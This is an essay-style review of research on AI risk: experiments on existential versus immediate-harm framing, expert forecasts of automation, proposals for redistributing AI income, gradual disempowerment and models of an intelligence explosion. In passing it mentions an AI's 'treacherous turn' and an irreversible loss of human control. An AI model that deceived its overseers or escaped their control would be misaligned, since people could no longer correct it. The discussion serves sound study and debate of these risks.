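*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

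This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that such claims of distraction are generally false. But the experiments measured how worried people felt after reading headlines, whereas *Nature*'s editors were also concerned with what governments and researchers do. A parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose which risks to address, which a survey respondent doesn't have to do. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

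Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in such a scenario. In their tests, messages about nearer harms, such as losing a job, raised more concern. If they are right, campaigners whose main worry is superintelligence might do better to talk about unemployment.

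Others have tried to bring the two camps together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns overlap more than the division suggests. For example, methods for explaining an AI system's decisions could help a person whose loan application it rejected, and could help researchers detect the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom feared. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommend separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, and warn that the dispute could leave both short-term and long-term risks unmanaged. Still, the two sets of concerns sometimes conflict. Letting anyone download powerful AI models keeps a few companies from controlling them, but makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

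### Preparing early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason to act before anyone knows what is coming. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two totals are similar, overall research effort should grow far faster than it ever has.

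MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would be hard to cope with because technology would speed up but people and institutions would not. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

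MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a superintelligence that shares our values would solve some of these problems for us, but they argue that others would arrive before such a system does. Some opportunities would also close early. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. They suggest spreading data centres and chip factories across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make decisions, and starting work on laws for digital beings and for resources in space.

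Critics object that early preparation is guesswork, and the history of the subject partly supports them. Chalmers's plan to confine early AI to a sealed simulation, for example, did not suit systems that had learned from the internet. A detailed plan for digital rights could prove equally unsuitable. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that guessing is unavoidable, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its future. She adds that the guesses are only rough and often justify more investigation rather than action.

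Her reply best supports measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful in many different futures, such as training officials to understand AI. It doesn't justify acting on every guess, and laws about resources in space are harder to defend on these grounds unless MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that it will soon be too late to write them.

### What AI researchers expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll of experts. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of matching most human professionals by 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it contacted about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies.

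The survey has two measures of full automation. On AI Impacts's definitions, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. The researchers' dates for an even chance of each were decades apart:

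| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reports the first two rounds, explains the later date by saying that businesses must also adopt the machines before jobs are automated. But the survey asked only whether people could build the machines. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of writing code or folding laundry when they read "every task", and of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation".

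Whatever the cause, a change of wording moved the experts' answer by about 70 years, from 2047 to 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and finds that the median expert gave full automation a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Anyone who quotes 2047 for the singularity and 2116 for the end of jobs as independent findings is mostly reporting how the survey phrased its questions.

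In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. In the 2024 round, the median answer to the general question was 10 per cent, up from 5. The question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power, so these are not estimates of extinction alone.

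Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result. The estimates may still be unreliable, since experts on building AI have no track record of predicting extinction.

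The researchers also disagreed on what to do. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent wanted faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent wanted slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though the two surveys are not directly comparable.

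### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that, overall, the researchers had predicted the pace of progress roughly correctly. Since then, progress has been faster than most predictions.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

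Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. The biggest forecasting error was also in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A year later their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

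Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he had only half expected the faster trend to last. He had also misjudged how scores rise. An improvement that takes a model's score from 2 to 4 per cent doubles it, so an equal improvement takes a score from 10 per cent to 20, not 12.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7, although the forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Individuals were much less reliable than medians. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges they were 90 per cent sure of, and found the ranges so narrow that, on his example question, at most half of the readers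 could be right whatever happened.

Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but Todd thinks they were right that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's results therefore give less reason to move up the expected date of mass unemployment than that of superintelligence.

### Is "long-term" still the right label?

Several people who work on AI safety now put the danger within a few years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are personal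 judgements by people who chose this work partly because they were worried. But if Hubinger is right, the expected loss is more than 800 million people, nearly all of them already alive, so the case for paying attention now hardly depends on the far future.

Job losses are also now expected sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, describes a survey in which economists, technology workers and forecasters expected fewer people to be in the labour force under the fastest AI progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally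 strong. The two groups therefore disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about what that would mean for jobs.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in 2020 that "long-term" combines several questions: how far off an effect is, how advanced the AI causing it would be, how certain it is and how extreme. An intelligence explosion might be close but still very uncertain. Mass unemployment might begin with systems much like today's and take decades to spread. The term best describes how long the effects would last. Extinction is permanent, whereas the unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' model ends once workers have changed occupations.

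## 2020 to 2026: who would hold income and power

Workers who can expect a new job within a year or two need unemployment benefit and retraining. If machines did nearly all the work, people who owned no machines would need a permanent income from another source, and whoever provided it would have power over them.

### What justice would require

In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, five people own the companies whose AI and robots do all the work. The other 95 own nothing, and nobody will hire them. The machines produce £10 million worth of goods a year. The government can tax the owners' profits and share the money equally among all 100 people, but the owners invest less as the tax rises. In this example, output therefore falls, slowly at first and then quickly.

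| Tax on profits | Total output | Income of each non-owner | Income of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £10 million | £0 | £2,000,000 |
| 25% | £9 million | £22,500 | £1,372,500 |
| 50% | £8 million | £40,000 | £840,000 |
| 75% | £5 million | £37,500 | £287,500 |
| 100% | £1 million | £10,000 | £10,000 |

John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Of these five tax rates, 50 per cent satisfies the principle, and it leaves each owner 21 times as rich as everyone else. A 75 per cent tax would narrow the gap to less than eight times, but the poorest would have £2,500 less. The principle therefore allows large fortunes, but only to the extent that the incentives they provide benefit the poorest. If AI also managed the companies, nobody would need a reward for hard work, and the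 only incentive left to protect would be the one to save and invest. Rawls also wanted citizens to have a fair chance of political influence whatever their wealth, and a country with five very rich families might not meet that requirement at any of the lower tax rates.

Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. On this view, if the five owners built their companies with their own money and customers paid willingly, the profits are theirs, and taxing those profits to support the other 95 people would violate the owners' rights. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. That comparison fits badly with income earned by machines, but he defended property in general, not just wages.

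Under his theory, nobody may claim natural resources if this leaves other people worse off than if the resources had stayed free to use. Restrepo's proof that workers could do as well in a zone without AI suggests that owning the machines alone might be allowed, but buying up the land and energy might not. People must also have acquired their property justly. The American senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". If companies took writers' work without any right to it, a libertarian should want them to compensate those writers, but not everyone.

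The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that freedom requires both the permission and the means to do what you might want to do. Much of today's wealth comes from natural resources and inherited technology that nobody alive created, so he thinks everyone has an equal claim to it. He would pay this out as the highest basic income the economy can sustain, with no requirement to work. In the example, he would choose the same 50 per cent tax as Rawls.

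Rawls and Van Parijs disagree about people who prefer not to work. Rawls thought that someone who surfs all day off Malibu should support himself, since other people should not have to work for his benefit. Under full automation this objection fails, because nobody has to work to support the surfer. It applies again if, say, 30 of the 95 still have jobs. Van Parijs answers that jobs are then scarce and valuable, and that those who hold them owe something to those who cannot get one.

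### Cash payments

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, regardless of income or employment. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that an equal payment does not by itself narrow the gap between any two people, so its effect on inequality depends mainly on who pays for it. They also warn that a fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. It would have to rise with income from capital, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that.

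Opponents of a basic income have usually worried that recipients would stop working. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, tested this between 2020 and 2023. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants $1,000 a month for three years and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, had low incomes and lived in Texas or Illinois. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced work by between one and two hours a week. Growiec and colleagues report that similar trials generally find limited effects on work.

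The design was strong enough to show what the money did to the recipients, but a permanent payment to everyone might have a larger or smaller effect on working hours. Someone who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep her job. A thousand recipients spread over two states are too few to change rents, wages or the general expectation that adults work, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments. A permanent, universal payment could change all of these.

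Alaska comes closer, because it has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. But *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the payment at $1,000 to $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on. We also can't learn much from either case about full automation, when employers would have no use for the extra hours people might work.

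Cost is the harder problem. Paying $1,000 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly four fifths of what the federal government now collects. The government could afford this if AI made the country several times richer and the new wealth could be taxed.

### Public stakes and voluntary promises

A government could own shares in companies instead of taxing their profits every year. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see this as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI takes over most work, the shares become very valuable just as people need the money.

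The government could hold the shares in a fund or give them to individuals, a scheme known as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares. Otherwise people who needed cash would sell to those who had it, and ownership would soon be concentrated again.

Sanders introduced the boldest version in June 2026. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, about $1,030 per American. Paying each person $1,000 a month would take nearly twelve times as much, so the fund could replace wages only if AI shares rose enormously.

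The fund would also have votes, and seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could block company decisions they judged bad for the country. This would give the public some control as well as income, but it would also give the government power over companies that might help decide elections. Critics quoted in Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* fear that large state holdings would discourage innovation. The New Republic objects that the public would have a stake in the success of companies that displace workers, build unpopular data centres and use vast amounts of electricity.

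Some AI companies and their leaders have proposed their own versions of public payments or funds. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and that Elon Musk wants the federal government to send cheques for a "universal high income". President Trump has also shown interest in an AI fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned a tenth of OpenAI would find it harder to let the company fail. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a policy newsletter, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind existing wealth funds. Norway's oil, for instance, could not be moved to another country to avoid the state's claim on it.

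In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign a "windfall clause", a contract to give away part of their profits if they ever become enormous. In their illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's output, 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits from there up to 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that.

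Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and one company makes $2 trillion. It owes 1 per cent of $900 billion plus 20 per cent of $1 trillion, which is $209 billion. The total is huge, but it comes to only $26 for each of the world's eight billion people. Even Nozick could accept this remedy, because the owners choose it. But its being voluntary is also its weakness, because a company has little to lose by signing while such profits are unlikely and a great deal to gain by escaping once they arrive, perhaps by moving its business to a firm that never signed. OpenAI dropped a similar commitment when it reorganised in 2025. It had originally capped what its investors could earn, so that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent.

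### What to tax when wages shrink

Most governments rely heavily on taxes on work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when capital gets 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital gets 90 per cent. Governments would lose their main source of money just when more people needed help.

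| Tax on | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Does not discourage investment | Leaves ownership as concentrated as before |
| Tokens (the units of text an AI system processes) | Sales taxes already provide a way to collect it | Raises little if AI software becomes very cheap |
| Computing hardware and robots | Falls on equipment that may earn much of the income | People build less of it, or build it abroad |
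| All income from capital | Has the widest reach | Investors can move abroad or stop saving |
| Land and minerals | They cannot move or shrink | They earn only about 5 per cent of world income |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper, covers a similar range of proposals, including taxes that companies would pay in shares. *Position* (2026) argues for a token tax and outlines a three-stage audit to enforce it. Korinek and Lockwood would charge such a tax only to consumers. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay nothing, because taxing its tools would make treatment more expensive to provide.

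How long a token tax would be useful depends on who ends up with the profits. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware it runs on, which would leave a token tax with almost nothing to collect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes instead that competition eliminates lasting profits on hardware and that the durable surplus is the markup the AI model's owner charges, so a robot tax reaches little of AI's value in its simulation. The markup, a quarter of the value of automated mental work, is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, so governments should probably avoid relying on either tax alone.

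### The argument over taxing capital

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because equipment needed workers to use it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated equipment, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality.

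The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would rise towards the figures for wealth and shares. A house in Kansas City would not protect its owner, since it contributes nothing to an automated economy.

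Trammell and Patel accept that capital would be hard to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. With a 5 per cent return, it takes most of a decade before she has twice as much in the low-tax country, but with a 100 per cent return it takes less than a year. They therefore want countries to agree on a common tax, and would rely especially on taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

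Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that the tax would fall on workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent a year after tax. If the government takes half, machines must earn 8 per cent before tax, so people build fewer of them until they are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop investors from moving their money to avoid the tax, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. If savers are this inflexible, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

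Albrecht also doubts that the labour share will ever reach zero. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better models replace it. If savers also want a 3 per cent return, capital could outgrow labour without limit only if machines kept earning more than 33 per cent a year, however many there were.

His objection is a good reason not to tax capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It does not apply in the country of 100, where there are no wages to lower, although Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would still slow growth. The objection also holds only if savers refuse a lower return. A billionaire who saves because he cannot spend his fortune, or because he likes the influence it brings, may go on saving at a return of 2 per cent.

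A tax on consumption avoids much of the problem, since it treats money the same whether people spend it now or later. Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as long as people do most of the consuming. They would tax AI systems' capital directly, at about 4 per cent a year in their simplest model, if those systems eventually accumulated wealth for their own purposes. Trammell and Patel object that a flat consumption tax can pay for a generous income while all the capital ends up with a few owners. Only someone who cares about living standards but not about power could accept that.

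### Would states still look after their people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI takeover or sudden leap in capabilities. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need people to run the economy, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff government offices. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and soldiers who come from the population may refuse to fire on civilians.

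AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes would come from AI companies, machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and surveillance could stop a protest before it began. This could happen without any leader planning it, because countries and companies that kept people in these roles would fall behind those that did not. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing influence. In the worse case, machines would outbid them for land and energy.

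*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument and names it after the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often neglect their people because the government gets its money from those resources. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want them, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. They also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average developed country in 2022. By comparison, Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

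Oil states vary a great deal in how widely they share their wealth. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both poor autocracies in the 1970s and later had similar resource income of just over $8,000 a head. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil.

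The general pattern is less certain than the phrase "resource curse" implies. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* reports studies in which democracies manage resources better, but warns that many of these studies have methodological problems. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* discusses a 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad that casts doubt on whether resource wealth slows growth or damages institutions at all.

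The comparison supports a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's. A government whose money does not depend on its citizens can neglect them, but it doesn't have to, and institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to help prevent neglect. That is encouraging for established democracies, where much of the AI industry is. But every country so far, including the worst oil states, has needed human soldiers and clerks, so no historical case can show what would happen without them.

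Most pensioners neither work nor fight, and many pay little tax, yet democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because they vote. This shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people's labour keeps the government in check.

Trammell and Patel offer a stranger reason for hope. People can have power because others need them or because they can do damage, and AI may give many people dangerous abilities. Societies would have to find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared, which Trammell and Patel compare to people having to go to the gym to stay fit after physical work declined. But a democracy that depended on its citizens' ability to make biological weapons would not be safe, and Trammell and Patel do not say what a milder version would look like.

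Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened organise, strike and vote, and they act on what they expect. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank, and people who expect to lose their jobs to machines might revolt before machines can do those jobs. He calls such a revolt a "social singularity". The possibility of revolt makes a gradual loss of power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a better result, since a revolt can fail or bring a dictator to power.

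A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong dismissed its concern entirely, arguing that AI able to automate the whole economy would be dangerous enough to kill everyone first. That may be true if nobody solves the control problem, but solving it would make the question of whom the people controlling the AI will look after more pressing.

### Countries that own little AI

Now suppose the five owners in the example live abroad. The government of the other 95 people cannot tax the owners' fortunes, and those 95 have no income to spend on anything it could tax. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within such a country is the same whether foreigners or independent AI systems take the profits.

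Building data centres at home would be of limited help. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a country can tax part of the income from servers on its soil, but the markup on the AI model goes to the model's owner wherever the servers are. A country could tax the licence fees that its companies send abroad, but treaties usually keep such taxes low. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country. These contributions are harder to avoid because customers do not move, but the proposal works only where customers still have money.

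Poor countries have mostly caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this to end with full automation, after which each country's income would be roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Only a few countries would have enough minerals to avoid this, and foreigners already own many of those minerals. Of the remedies above, only the windfall clause was designed for people everywhere, and Sanders's fund would pay only Americans. Rich countries might share more than that, but poor countries would have little to offer in return.

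### Using unrest to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, see mass job loss as an opportunity to secure a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. They want the ban to prevent human extinction, but doubt that warnings about extinction will achieve it. Other philosophers had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using the public's alarm. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that people may see a small accident as a fault engineers can fix, and that a large one may come too late. They argue that unemployment is harder to dismiss, and that trade unions can organise across borders in a way that a small group of AI safety researchers cannot.

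For this to work, the job losses would have to be sudden. When people lose their jobs gradually, governments can calm them with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to support faster automation at first and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income, even though these measures would help the people who lose their jobs.

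Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy is "ethically dubious". It would let people suffer real harm to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Skilled people with no jobs might turn to terrorism, and angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders who would never sign a treaty. AI might also become dangerous before enough people had lost their jobs, though Sterri and Skjelbred expect investors to demand profitable products along the way.

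They defend the strategy by saying that society already allows firms to replace workers with machines, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. This defence undermines itself, because the strategy aims to stop advanced AI. The displaced workers would be harmed by automation while the campaign tried to block many of the benefits that are supposed to justify it.

The strategy also depends on deception. Sterri and Skjelbred realise that workers would not trust people who had helped to destroy their jobs, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the victims. They leave open whether the link between the groups could stay secret. A more honest campaign could organise people who had already lost their jobs and demand both an income for them and a ban. By Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning, it would attract less support, because people who receive help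 are less angry.

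## 2025 and 2026: is AI speeding up AI research?

Anyone planning a ban on advanced AI, or an income for people without work, needs some idea of how much time they have. That depends largely on whether AI has started to speed up its own development. In 2025, El Louadi wrote that people still controlled every stage of AI research. Since then, AI companies have published figures on how much of the work their models do, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine its internal records. Those records are easier to interpret with a model of how advances in AI feed back into AI research.

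### How fast would automated research go?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out such a model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI that can do everything human AI researchers do, while the number of computer chips stays fixed. The AI can then improve only the software, which here includes training methods, network designs, data and the programs built around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which improve the software further, but the easy improvements also run out.

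The balance between these two effects is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

If r is 2, then by the time total effort has doubled, efficiency has doubled twice, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but with four times as many researchers it takes half the time. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of effort gives only 1.4 times as many researchers. They also have twice as much work to do, so they need about 1.4 times as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

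The table also shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes and how much efficiency would rise in a year if the first doubling took one month.

| r | Next doubling of total effort takes | Next doubling of efficiency takes | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | twice as long | 13 times as high |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times as long | 1.35 times as long | 46 times as high |
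| 1 | the same time | the same time | 4,096 times as high |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 0.89 times as long | infinite after nine months |
| 2 | half as long | 0.71 times as long | infinite after three and a half months |

As with earlier models of this kind, an infinite result means that the equations no longer describe anything real. The top rows matter as much. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, a fourfold increase per year. Even with r at 0.5, the first year of automated research would bring more improvement than that, and it would start from AI that could already do its makers' jobs.

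However, the one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson reason that the chips used to train an advanced model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and soon millions, so AI would do far more research than people do now. If the first doubling still took six months and r was 0.5, efficiency would only triple in a year.

### What r might be

Nobody can measure r in a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate it from human work by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 by the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic problem.

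These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as methods applied after the main training and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could make the figures too low by up to a factor of two, and they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and the researchers in their scenario would not. The lower range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and the adjustments used to reach it are larger than the difference between those outcomes.

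The shortage of chips matters because AI researchers learn mostly from experiments. A million automated researchers sharing one company's chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

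Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to try to determine whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their model suggests that researchers can, and the other suggests that they cannot.

Some improvements may also help only in very large systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which a model's capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the software. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power. They cite evidence that AI software has improved more for large systems than for small ones. However, this may be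 because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that suited larger systems.

Training also takes time, often months for the most powerful models. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. Each generation could then arrive sooner than the last, at least until training reached some minimum length.

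### Chips and factories

If a chip shortage stalled software research, AI might help supply more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, which would probably start in the order shown here.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress speeds up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² times |
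| Chip design | Research at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The chances are for each loop alone and don't account for regulation or war. The last column shows how much each loop could add to effective computing power before approaching physical limits, using only energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they are mostly judgement. The reasoning behind their order is more solid. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so factory production grows at a constant rate even without new ideas, and that rate rises if the robots' designs improve at all. Software research isn't guaranteed to sustain a constant growth rate in this way.

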